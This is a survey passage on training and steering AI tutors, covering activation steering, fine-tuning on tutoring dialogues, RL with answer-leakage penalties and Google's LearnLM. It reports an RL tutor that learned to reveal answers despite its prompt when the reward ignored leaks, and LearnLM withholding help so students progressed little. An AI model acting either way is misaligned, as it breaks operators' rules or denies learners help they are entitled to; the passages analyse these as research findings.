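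A graph drawn for one kind of teaching may not suit another. Pal and colleagues included a tutor modelled on StratL in their tests with Qwen2.5-7B. In the three-problem sessions, its students solved all three problems 44% of the time, twice as often as with the Socratic prompt, but it still intervened needlessly in 77% of sessions. On single problems, its success rate was 70%, against 76% for the Socratic prompt.

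All of these systems ultimately ask for a move in words, and the model may carry it out badly. *PIVOT*, by Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), acts on the model's internal state instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, for every token. For a given teaching move, PIVOT learns another list, v, and changes the state to

h + α × v

at 12 of the layers, where α sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same. To find v, the researchers had Qwen3.5-9B write many replies, used a model judge to label the move in each one, and adjusted v so that replies with the wanted move became more likely than the others.

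There are seven moves, ranging from "Go on" through hints to stating the answer. With α at 1.5, the model made the requested move in 89% of replies on maths dialogues and in 81% on conversations between real students and a chatbot, which PIVOT had not trained on. About a quarter of the replies in each set failed a check for relevance to the conversation. Relevance stayed near the unsteered level at moderate values of α and fell sharply above 2. Some moves are hard to separate. With α at 1, the model gave plain feedback when requested only 48% of the time, because it tended to add a hint or an explanation. Subtracting a little of the lists for the moves it confused with feedback raised this to 73%.

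In August 2026, Fawzi and colleagues reported a study in which 30 maths teachers controlled the moves with sliders. Afterwards, 22 preferred the conversation they had steered, 3 preferred one produced from the same prompt without steering, and 5 had no preference. The design of the comparison favoured steering, because the teachers could adjust and regenerate their own conversation until they were satisfied with it.

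PIVOT carries out a teaching move but doesn't choose which one to use, and each setting applies to a whole conversation. The teachers chose different moves for different students. They used hints throughout, but they asked students who were stuck or off track to explain their reasoning and gave more direct explanations to those who were passive or unsure.

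## Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues and by reinforcement learning

Developers have fine-tuned tutor models on recorded dialogues, on pairs of better and worse replies, and by reinforcement learning (RL) with simulated students. Imitating dialogues quickly teaches a model to sound like a tutor. RL has done more to stop small models from giving answers away, but only when the reward penalizes doing so. By 2026, some tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters matched or beat much larger prompted models on tests that resembled their training.

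### Learning to reproduce a tutor's replies

To prepare dialogues for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a program cuts each one just before a tutor's turn. The text before the cut becomes the input, and the tutor's actual reply becomes the target. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(uₙ | dialogue so far, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁),

where uₙ is the n-th token of the tutor's reply. If the tutor wrote "What" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.6, it adds only 0.5.

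The loss depends on the tutor's words but not on the reasons for them. One tutor may ask a question because the student is nearly there, and another may ask it out of habit, but the training target is the same. Every token also counts equally, so "Good job!" has the same weight as a hint of the same length.

Most of the projects described here used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a model with far fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical pair contains about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million.

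### TeachLM and the recorded lessons

Perczel and colleagues trained TeachLM on Polygence's recordings, which cover more than 150 subjects and follow projects that usually last four to six months. They transcribed the audio and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct the grammar, remove interjections such as "gotcha" and tutors' personal anecdotes, and merge consecutive remarks by the same speaker. These edits protected privacy and gave the model cleaner text, but probably removed some of the ways tutors build rapport.

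To set a human standard, the researchers analysed 80,000 hours of lessons. They had leading 2025 models tutor a simulated student they had fine-tuned on real students' turns. Each result came from 100 conversations, ten with each of ten simulated students.

| Measure | Human tutors | Most untuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
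| Questions per turn that contains any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Share of known facts about the student uncovered | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding experience before a coding project | nearly always | 50–80% |

Perczel and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both models moved closer to the human tutors on all six measures. Training doubled the student's talk time and made conversations about 50% longer. The models soon learned to write shorter turns and ask fewer questions at once. They took much longer to learn to find out about the student, and even after tuning they uncovered far less than the human tutors had.

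These gains don't show that fine-tuning was necessary. Perczel and colleagues concede that a certain kind of prompt could also score well, but they report no test of one. The human figures come from spoken lessons, so a text tutor that raises a student's share of the words to 30% isn't necessarily teaching better. The simulated student and TeachLM were trained on the same company's lessons, which may have made them unusually well suited to each other.

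Members of the team also posed as students and found TeachLM less wordy and better at exploring a student's background. But the paper describes its authors as poor impersonators of students, which is why they trained a simulated student.

### What a few hundred dialogues can teach

A model can learn a tutor's manner from far less data. For *GeoDial*, Pal Chowdhury, Rooein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,341 geometry dialogues between experienced maths teachers and a simulated student who had made a mistake. At each turn, the teacher chose one of 16 teaching moves, could highlight part of the diagram, and decided whether to begin with positive or negative feedback. Three language models then suggested wordings, and the teacher picked one or wrote their own. Each batch of six dialogues cost £14, so the 237 batches cost about £3,300, not counting small bonuses.

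The researchers fine-tuned seven downloadable models on 800 of the dialogues and had them predict the teacher's next turn in 400 others. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the categories. The 16 moves fall into five types.

| Model | Type of move | Specific move | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random turn from the data | 25.5 | 12.8 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 32.7 | 18.0 | 53.6 |
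| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted | 29.4 | 12.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, fine-tuned | 46.5 | 31.2 | 72.1 |

The prompt described every move, yet the prompted models predicted the teacher's choice only slightly better than a random turn did. Two good teachers might choose different moves, so this doesn't mean the models taught badly. Fine-tuning made the models considerably more like these teachers, and the first 200 dialogues improved them the most.

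Two researchers also compared 100 replies from before and after fine-tuning. The original models tended to explain a geometry rule at every stage of the lesson, even at the end, when the teacher had only said goodbye. The fine-tuned models more often acknowledged a correct step, asked about the student's approach or pointed to part of the diagram.

But the tuned models' replies could be formulaic, and often used "That's right," "Not exactly" and "Can you walk me through...". They were also sometimes less specific. A tuned model might ask the student to compare two highlighted regions, whereas the original model had named the relevant theorem.

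The stock phrases probably came from how the researchers collected the data. They prompted models to suggest wordings to the teachers, giving "That's right!" and "Not Exactly" as examples of feedback, and the teachers took 77% of their messages from those suggestions. The tuned models were therefore imitating the prompted output of other models as well as the teachers' choices.

Imitation also discouraged rare actions. The teacher had highlighted no angle in about 83% of turns, so predicting no highlight was usually correct. On turns where the teacher had highlighted angles, Qwen3-VL-32B's score for choosing the right ones fell from 13.4 to 7.2 after fine-tuning. In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the turns with highlights three times as often improved the results. Full explanations may be similarly rare in dialogues that consist mostly of questions, and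 a model trained on such dialogues could learn to avoid explaining even when a student needs it.

### Rewarding a whole dialogue

A model trained by imitation learns to continue conversations in which a tutor wrote the earlier messages, but in use it must continue from its own. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues avoided this mismatch in TutorRL, a method in which the tutor learns from dialogues it has produced itself. One round works like this:

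1. The tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, has eight separate conversations about the same maths problem with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B.
2. After each conversation, the student answers the problem eight times. The share of correct answers is r_sol.
3. A judge, Qwen2.5-14B, decides twice whether the tutor gave away too much and twice whether its style was suitable. If all four verdicts are favourable, r_ped is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
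4. The program calculates a reward for each conversation and compares it with the average of the eight. It makes the tutor's replies more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below.

The reward is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ,

where λ sets the penalty for a dialogue that the judge rejects. Suppose the student gets 60% of the answers right, so r_sol is 0.6. If λ is 0, the reward is 0.6 whatever the judge decides. If λ is 0.75, an accepted dialogue still earns 0.6, but a rejected one earns 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15.

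An invented group of three dialogues shows how this changes what the tutor learns. The numbers in brackets are differences from the group's average.

| What the tutor does | r_sol | Judge | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 1.0 | rejects | 1.0 (+0.4) | 0.25 (−0.10) |
| Gives useful hints | 0.6 | accepts | 0.6 (0) | 0.6 (+0.25) |
| Encourages but doesn't help | 0.2 | accepts | 0.2 (−0.4) | 0.2 (−0.15) |

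Without a penalty, training makes stating the answer more likely. With λ at 0.75, it makes giving the hints more likely. A leak can still increase the total reward if it raises r_sol by more than λ, for example from 0.1 to 0.9. When λ is above 1, no leak that the judge detects can increase the total reward.

The program gives the same credit to everything the tutor wrote in a dialogue. If the tutor asks an excellent question in a conversation that fails, it therefore becomes less likely to ask that question again, and it needs many dialogues to learn which of its moves helped.

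### What TutorRL learned

The table gives the results on 500 problems held out from training. A different model, Gemma 3 27B, checked for leaks.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| The same, SFT | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| The same, preference optimisation | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| The same, RL with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| The same, RL with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
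| The same, RL with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| The same, RL with λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| The same, RL with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024, prompted | 33.1 | 35.2% |

With λ at 0.75, RL more than doubled the student's gain with the small model and cut the model's leakage by almost two thirds. The trained model also leaked much less than the prompted GPT-4o, though its student gained less.

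Training enforces only what the reward measures, and it can make a model much less likely to follow a norm that the prompt still states. With λ = 0, the reward ignored leaked answers, although the system prompt forbade revealing the answer "at any point in time". The model obeyed that instruction in about 70% of dialogues before training and about 10% afterward.

A larger penalty didn't always reduce leakage, which was higher with λ at 1.0 than at 0.75. The gap is too large to come from the choice of 500 test problems alone and probably reflects differences between training runs, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge can be unstable. A developer should therefore train more than one tutor before concluding that one value of λ is better than another.

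The comparison with SFT also provides little evidence about learning from good teachers, because the model was trained on a selection of its own replies. The researchers had the untuned Qwen model produce dialogues, kept about 14,000 replies that the judge accepted, and trained on those.

Even so, SFT did well on some tests of single replies. On MathTutorBench with the short prompt, it raised the win rate against human teachers from 37% to 64%, compared with 57% for the RL tutor trained with λ = 1.25. With the prompt that listed teaching norms, the RL tutor won 72% of the time and the SFT tutor 58%.

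A tutor that the judges approve of can also be wrong. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one dialogue from the λ = 0.75 tutor as a good example of guidance. The problem describes a student who meant to square a number but pressed the square-root key and got 9, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor helps its student find that the original number was 81. It then states that the correct answer would also have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The student repeats 81, and the tutor praises the student.

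### Changing the reward and the simulated student

In a January 2026 study, Lee and colleagues also rewarded the tutor's hidden reasoning. They prompted the tutor to reason using the mathematician George Pólya's four steps (understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back), and had a judge rate how good that reasoning was as teaching. The reward combined this rating with the student's improvement and the quality of the dialogue.

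The reasoning became more structured and focused more on teaching decisions. The trained models also did better on educational tests outside maths tutoring, although they had trained only on maths dialogues. But a model can learn to write reasoning that a judge likes without teaching better, so the dialogues matter more than the reasoning. The study's best tutor still gave away the answer in 17% of its dialogues, and prompts found by automatic search later came close to its combined score.

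Adding reasoning without a separate reward for it had mixed effects in TutorRL. It lowered the λ = 1.5 tutor's gain from 21.2 to 17.0 points, but raised the gain from 12.6 to 20.5 points in a stricter version, where any rejected dialogue received a fixed penalty regardless of r_sol. Leakage rose slightly in both cases.

*PEARL* (2026) gives its judge information about what the simulated student understands at each stage, so the judge can assess whether a hint suited the student. An incomplete dialogue can't earn a positive teaching reward, and a long one incurs a penalty. These rules should discourage the tutor from withholding the answer without helping the student make progress.

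Another weakness is that TutorRL's tutor practised with only one simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, so it may have learned what helps that model rather than what helps a child. *StudentSim* (2026) replaces the prompted student with one trained to respond as real students do. In a small test on chess, the tutor offered guidance, the simulated student revised its move, and the reward depended partly on the student's response. People rated the resulting tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and one trained only by imitation. However, chess moves are easy to score, and the paper presents the test only as a proof of concept.

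The strongest recent results come from EDUARDO, an RL recipe that Macina and colleagues published in October 2026. It aims to reward what students can do by themselves after tutoring. Macina and colleagues used the same settings to train downloadable models with 4 to 27 billion weights. They found that a reward for learning isn't enough on its own, and that whether it favours teaching or telling depends on how the test measures learning.

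With a plain prompt, the 27-billion-parameter version was the best tutor they tested on TutorMoments, and it used several times less hidden reasoning. It also had the highest win rate against human teachers on MathDial. Training can evidently give a model good habits that others show only when told. But explicit instructions greatly improve leading models on TutorMoments, so this result doesn't establish that training beats the best prompt. EDUARDO also trained with a single unchanging simulated student, and Macina and colleagues measured learning only in mathematics.

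### Imitation followed by rewards

Many developers now train a model to imitate a tutor's manner, then use reinforcement learning to improve its decisions. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) reports that this reduced direct answers from Qwen2.5-7B. *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach more fully, using Qwen3.5-4B to tutor learners of English.

Their data came from 260 real text-chat lessons with two teachers and 13 learners. They labelled each teacher's turn with one or more of 13 strategies, such as giving a hint, pointing out an error or acknowledging what the learner had said. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote eight replies to each situation. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored them on five qualities, taking into account the real teacher's reply and strategy. The average of these scores could add at most one point to the reward, and giving too much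 help subtracted one point.

The test had 78 situations. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, except for the last column.

| Model | Overall | Right move | Leaves work to the learner | Concise | Too much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untuned | 0.629 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 34.6% |
| TACT's tutor | 0.832 | 0.692 | 0.801 | 0.878 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, prompted | 0.829 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 9.0% |
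| GLM-5.2, prompted | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.708 | 0.734 | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 0.806 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.728 | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 0.774 | 0.724 | 0.619 | 0.712 | 26.9% |

Training made a very small model competitive with leading ones, but mainly by making it restrained and brief. All four prompted models in the table were better than it at choosing the right kind of move for the moment. This fits the pattern in TeachLM, where training changed the model's manner sooner than its judgement about the student.

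The tuned model's overall lead is too small to mean much, since its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.785 to 0.874. The tuned tutor also had an advantage because the same judge model and rubric were used in both training and testing.

Fifty learners provided more independent evidence by rating the tutors without knowing which was which. They gave the tuned model an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for the untuned model and 5.47 for the prompted DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, they rated the tuned model 5.30 for helping them correct their own mistakes, below DeepSeek V4 Pro (5.38) and GLM-5.2 (5.48).

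Imitation alone raised the overall score only from 0.629 to 0.663, and RL accounted for the rest of the gain. But the imitation stage hardly changed the model, because it used about 6% of one pass through the data and a learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the weights) 1,250 times smaller than GeoDial's. RL worked well here, but we can't conclude from so little imitation training that imitation works badly.

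### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, so it doesn't need a simulated student, but collecting pairs from teachers is expensive. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, had language models write them instead. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a student's incorrect solution, and GPT-4.1 then made the reply worse in one respect, so that it contained a factual error, missed the mistake, addressed the wrong misunderstanding, revealed the answer or was less clear. This produced 29,390 pairs.

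The researchers first trained each model by imitation on about 200,000 tutor turns. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a good reply g and a bad reply b is

L = −log σ(β[log(p(g)/p₀(g)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))]),

where p₀ is the probability before this stage, p is the current one, and β sets how strongly a given change counts. The loss falls when the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one. When GPT-4.1's change had only made a reply less clear, the pair counted half, because many of those "worse" replies turned out to be acceptable paraphrases.

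GPT-5 checked 1,000 replies from each model for factual errors, including false statements about the student's work. The table gives the percentage without errors.

| Model | Student was wrong | Student was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT, dialogue only | 21.5 | 69.1 |
| The same after DPO | 42.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT, with solution and verdict | 39.7 | 78.1 |
| The same after DPO | 42.6 | 76.2 |
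| The same after DPO with 20,000 extra pairs | 57.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, SFT, with solution and verdict | 75.6 | 92.5 |
| The same after DPO | 70.6 | 63.2 |
| TutorRL's 7B tutor | 33.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 95.0 |

"With solution and verdict" means that the input included the correct solution and whether the student had solved the problem. This information helped a great deal. The extra pairs, in which a program had changed numbers in good replies, taught the model to copy figures more accurately. TutorRL's tutor had neither kind of help, but its low scores suggest that the error about 81 was not isolated.

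In all three comparisons, DPO on the original pairs made the model worse at responding to students who were right, probably because every pair began with an incorrect solution. The training therefore rewarded finding a mistake and never rewarded accepting correct work. For Qwen3-8B, supplying both the solution and the verdict limited the drop to about two points, but GPT-4.1-nano got much worse even with both.

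In a small human study, annotators preferred Qwen3-8B after SFT to the untuned version in 67.6% of comparisons. They preferred the final DPO version to the SFT version in only 35.3%, though they could also declare a tie. They preferred the DPO version to GPT-5 in 19 of 35 comparisons (54.3%), which is too small a sample to show that either was better. GPT-5 most often lost because it revealed the final answer. Later models do this much less when given a suitable prompt, so the result against GPT-5 is weak evidence that a school now needs preference optimisation.

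### Loss of general ability

A tutor that gets worse at mathematics will also get worse at judging a student's work. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their tutors on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH500, a harder set.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| After SFT | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 87.0% | 76.4% |
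| After RL with the strict penalty | 86.1% | 73.6% |

SFT lowered the model's score by 7.3 points on GSM8K (the paper gives 7.5) and 9.4 on MATH500, while RL lowered it little. One reason may be that RL adjusts the likelihood of replies the model already produces, whereas SFT trains it towards a fixed text. TutorRL also includes a small penalty for moving away from the original model. But the learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT than for RL, and this setting may explain part of the difference.

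The RL tutor in this test was not the one with the best balance of gain and leakage. On MathTutorBench's word problems, the λ = 0.75 tutor's accuracy fell from 87% to 79%, close to the SFT tutor's 77%. RL can therefore preserve general ability, but it doesn't always. Lee and colleagues found that their tutors kept the original model's factual knowledge, but that finding doesn't cover problem-solving skill.

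### Data, privacy and upkeep

Training on real lessons creates privacy duties that training on simulated ones avoids. Polygence told participants at the start of every call that it was recording, left out those who had opted out, and removed tutors' personal details from the transcripts before training. Perczel and colleagues also trained simulated students to reproduce how particular students behaved, using a code for each student's project. A school can delete a student's details from a prompt, but removing that student's influence from a trained model may require training it again.

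Tuned models also become outdated quickly. GPT-5 was already available when Perczel and colleagues published TeachLM in October 2025, but they had to tune GPT-4o, OpenAI's most recent model without hidden reasoning that customers could fine-tune. A year later, Macina and colleagues tested the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B with only a plain prompt. It gave away the solution in 9% of dialogues, about the same rate as TutorRL's λ = 0.75 tutor. The two studies used different problems and judges, but a school that had paid for its own tuned tutor in 2025 would have had good reason to test it against a newer model with a prompt.

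A company that switches to a new model can reuse its tutoring dialogues and reward, but not the fine-tuned weights. EDUARDO's settings worked on models of several sizes. The company must still pay for another training run (about $400 for TutorRL's small model) and check again that the tutor withholds answers, gets its facts right and accepts correct work.

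## Training a general model to follow teaching instructions

A developer who fine-tunes a tutor builds one way of teaching into its weights, and must train again whenever a better base model appears. In 2024, Google's LearnLM team tried to avoid this by training a general model to follow whatever teaching instructions a prompt contains, which the team calls pedagogical instruction following. The training still changes the weights, but the teaching norms stay in the prompt, where a teacher can read and edit them.

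When both models had the same prompts, experts slightly preferred LearnLM to the model Google had started from. In a separate test, LearnLM almost never gave away answers, but the simulated students it tutored made little progress.

### Why the LearnLM team returned to prompts

The team's first tutor, LearnLM-Tutor, was a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.0. The Decoder reported that when the researchers introduced it in May 2024, they argued that AI had done little for education mainly because teachers' intuitions are hard to put into prompts and good evaluations are scarce. By December, they expected that prompting, despite its shortcomings, would remain the best way for developers to specify how a tutor behaves.

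*LearnLM* describes a change of course that followed more than 20 interviews and feedback from schools, education companies, non-profits and government agencies. According to the paper, good teaching varies so much with age, subject, language and culture that the right behaviour in one setting can be wrong in another. Developers most often asked for a model that follows system instructions accurately, even when a student tries to get around them. Fine-tuning a separate model for each product can work for a while, but it is expensive to maintain and better base models soon overtake the fine-tuned one.

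No single policy on students' requests would suit all of the team's own test scenarios. In one, the prompt for a Python course forbids the tutor from giving solutions or code and threatens it with firing if it reveals too much. In another, an undergraduate is preparing for a debate on nationalism, and the prompt tells the tutor to follow the student's requests. In classroom scenarios, the tutor should obey the school's instructions whatever the student says. When people study on their own, the tutor may defer to the learner if the learner's requests conflict with its instructions.

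Training towards one definition of good teaching also carries risks. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz fine-tuned a model on a fixed score for lesson plans, educators rated it lower. Their analysis of the weights suggests that the model had memorised its training text instead of learning to adapt.

Perczel and colleagues also start from the variety of good teaching but reach the opposite conclusion, that a model must learn from real lessons. The two positions differ mainly on situations the prompt doesn't mention, where the model follows its default behaviour. A model with better defaults would need a shorter prompt, so a developer could reasonably pursue both approaches.

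### How the training works

LearnLM's training has the same stages as an ordinary assistant's: supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and RL. It differs mainly in the data. Each dialogue for supervised fine-tuning begins with a system instruction that describes the specific teaching in that dialogue. The team found that training on vague instructions teaches the model to ignore instructions.

To see why, suppose the training data contain 100 dialogues with a stuck student. In half of them the tutor asks a question, and in the other half it explains. If all 100 begin with "Be a good tutor", the instruction doesn't help the model predict which move comes next. With or without the instruction, the best the model can do is give each move a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69.

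Now suppose the first 50 examples begin with "Ask a question before you explain anything" and the others with "Explain the idea, then check that the student has understood it". A model that uses the instruction can give the right move a probability of 0.95, which lowers the loss to 0.05. A model that ignores the instruction still has a loss of 0.69, so training now strengthens the link between the instruction and the reply.

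For the next stage, the team again started each conversation with a different teaching instruction. Human raters judged how well the model's replies followed it, and the team trained the reward model on these labels. The reward model, r(x, A), takes the system prompt as part of its input x, so it can score the same reply differently under different instructions. For example, "1/2 is 2/4, so the sum is 5/4" should score badly under "give hints only" and well under "write an answer key for the teacher".

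The team reports that supervised fine-tuning improved instruction following somewhat and that RL was significantly more effective, but gives no figures for the difference. It attributes the difference to raters' preferences capturing fine distinctions in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, the target text shows one acceptable reply but not which similar replies would break the instruction.

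The team tuned its first tutor after Gemini's standard training was complete. For LearnLM, it mixed the teaching data into each stage of that training, so the model was still being trained on its other skills. This should prevent the kind of loss that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw when supervised fine-tuning made their small tutor worse at mathematics. It also makes it easier to reuse the teaching data in the next version of Gemini.

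The instructions make it possible to train the model on a mix of ordinary conversations and teaching dialogues. A good assistant answers the question in an ordinary conversation, but in many teaching dialogues a good tutor doesn't. Without instructions, similar questions would be followed by opposite behaviour in the training data, and the model would learn a compromise between the two. The model can instead learn both behaviours and select between them based on the instructions in the prompt.

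Only a company with access to a model's general training data can use this method in full. A school can benefit from it by writing a prompt, but the quality of the prompt then matters more. A rater who scores adherence rewards a model for closely following even a poor instruction. If a teacher writes "always reply with a question", a well-trained model will reply with a question even when a student asks what area is.

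### LearnLM against its own base model

In late 2024, the team compared LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model the team had adapted to make it, and with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a type of learner, a plan for the conversation and a system prompt. Experienced tutors played the learners. Each tutor acted out a scenario with LearnLM and with one of the other models, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both models received the same system prompt, learning materials and opening message.

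This produced 2,360 conversations. A second group of experts then read them and made 10,192 assessments, with an average of three experts per pair. They compared the two tutors on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.

| Model | Experts' preference for LearnLM over it | Average words per reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +31% | 137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +13% | 130 |
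| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11% | 179 |
| LearnLM | | 174 |

These percentages measure the strength of the preference, not how often LearnLM won. If +100% means that every expert strongly preferred LearnLM, then on a scale from −3 to +3, where 1 is a slight preference, +13% is about 0.4 and the +31% over GPT-4o is about 0.9. Experts therefore preferred LearnLM on average, but many must have seen little difference or preferred the other tutor.

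The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro best shows what the training added, because LearnLM differs from that model mainly in the added teaching data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ from LearnLM in pretraining data, size and all later training, any of which could explain a preference. LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro also had the same prompts, so the +13% is what training added to prompting. Most comparisons of training and prompting also change the prompt or the model.

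The gain may have come from LearnLM following instructions better, or from it becoming more like a teacher whatever its prompt said. The team could have separated the two by giving LearnLM opposite instructions for the same student, such as "ask first" and "explain first", and measuring how far its behaviour changed.

The experts who had played the learners were less impressed than the second group, who had read the same conversations. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between it and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perhaps good teaching is easier to recognise from outside the conversation, or the readers gave too much credit to replies that looked like teaching.

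The team analysed 203 of the role-players' explanations. Of the 94 from people who preferred LearnLM, 34% mentioned whether a tutor gave away answers, compared with 19% of the 80 from people who preferred the other model. People who preferred LearnLM were also about twice as likely to mention being challenged or kept on topic. But one participant found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed it.

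### What has entered Gemini since

All four of these models are now out of date, and LearnLM's training has become part of the main Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 already included some of the improvements in December 2024. At its I/O conference in May 2025, Google announced that it was building LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5 (*Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*). In November 2026, Phillips (2026) announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Google was bringing its Guided Learning mode to Search and Google Classroom.

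The LearnLM team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 and published the results in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). The team used a similar method, again with 49 scenarios and identical system prompts for every model. 189 educators played learners in 1,333 match-ups, and 206 experts made 4,306 assessments of those match-ups. Excluding ties, the experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of match-ups.

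The table shows how often they judged Gemini a better tutor than each opponent. The last column gives the opponent's accuracy on a Khan Academy test of whether a model can tell correct maths work from mistakes. Gemini scored 87.4% on that test.

| Opponent | Gemini judged the better tutor | Opponent's accuracy on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (the version then in ChatGPT) | 61.0% | 79.6% |
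| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 85.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 81.8% | 78.4% |

Skill at finding mistakes evidently doesn't explain the preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost as accurate as Gemini but lost most of its match-ups, while ChatGPT-4o was much less accurate and came closest to Gemini as a tutor.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did best at matching reading level, a norm of style. When asked to rewrite articles for a particular school grade, it missed by an average of 0.99 grades. ChatGPT-4o was next, missing by 1.74.

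The arena is weaker evidence for LearnLM's training than the 2024 study because it didn't include a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro trained without the teaching data. Gemini's lead could come from that data or from anything else Google had improved. The two OpenAI versions show how much a model's standing can change between releases. Gemini's odds of beating the older GPT-4o were 4.5 (81.8 to 18.2), and its odds of beating ChatGPT-4o were 1.6. Under the statistical model Google used for its rankings, these odds imply that ChatGPT-4o would beat the older GPT-4o about 74% of the time, an advantage as large as Gemini's over o3.

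The role-players and the readers also disagreed about which model had better helped the role-players reach their learning goal. The role-players ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally, while the readers put Gemini first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it." The team concludes that what students find helpful in the moment often differs from good teaching. It also suggests that Socratic questioning depends partly on students trusting and respecting their teacher, and that students who see an AI system as a service may be less willing to put up with the questioning.

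Later results for Gemini models are mixed. *TEAS* (2026) credits LearnLM's training for Gemini 3 Pro's average of 2.5 out of 3 for Socratic teaching, compared with 1.0 for OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS 120B. But that test had only five questions, and a model with 8 billion parameters scored 2.2. In tests by Lee, Bae and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro often gave away the answer despite a teaching prompt, but Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom did so in tests by Macina and colleagues. A model that has had LearnLM's training may therefore still break a strict rule, such as not giving away the answer.

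Other companies' models have also become good at following teaching instructions. In the TutorMoments test, the explicit prompt improved Claude Opus 4.8's scores more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which shows that a model can respond strongly to teaching instructions without Google's particular data. The comparison doesn't show whose training is better, because Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model.

A model can also follow instructions well without understanding the student. Tio and colleagues cite 2026 research in which leading models did poorly at working out a student's state of mind and at judging which of two questions is harder.

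### Few leaked answers and little progress

The strongest evidence against LearnLM comes from the TutorRL study, in which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested two versions of the model. The table compares both versions with a prompted GPT-4o and three of the study's own RL tutors. The MathTutorBench reward model assigns the teaching score.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leakage rate | Teaching score |
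|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% | 5.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| TutorRL, strict penalty | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| The same, no reward for solving | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

In the study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, LearnLM had the highest teaching scores and the lowest gains. They suggest that LearnLM 2.0 Flash may penalise leaked answers too heavily, which would make it less useful to students who need more direct guidance.

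The test may also have put LearnLM at a disadvantage. The study's teaching prompt forbids revealing the answer and has no rule for a student who remains stuck, so a model trained to obey prompts would likely be especially cautious. Most of the problems were also ones the simulated student very rarely got right, so a tutor that relied on questions might well reach the 16-turn limit before the student solved the problem.

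Leaks also make GPT-4o's gain hard to compare with LearnLM's. GPT-4o leaked in 35.2% of dialogues, and a leak can raise the solve rate on a problem by up to 100 points, from never solved to always solved. Leaks could therefore in principle account for GPT-4o's entire gain of 33.1 points.

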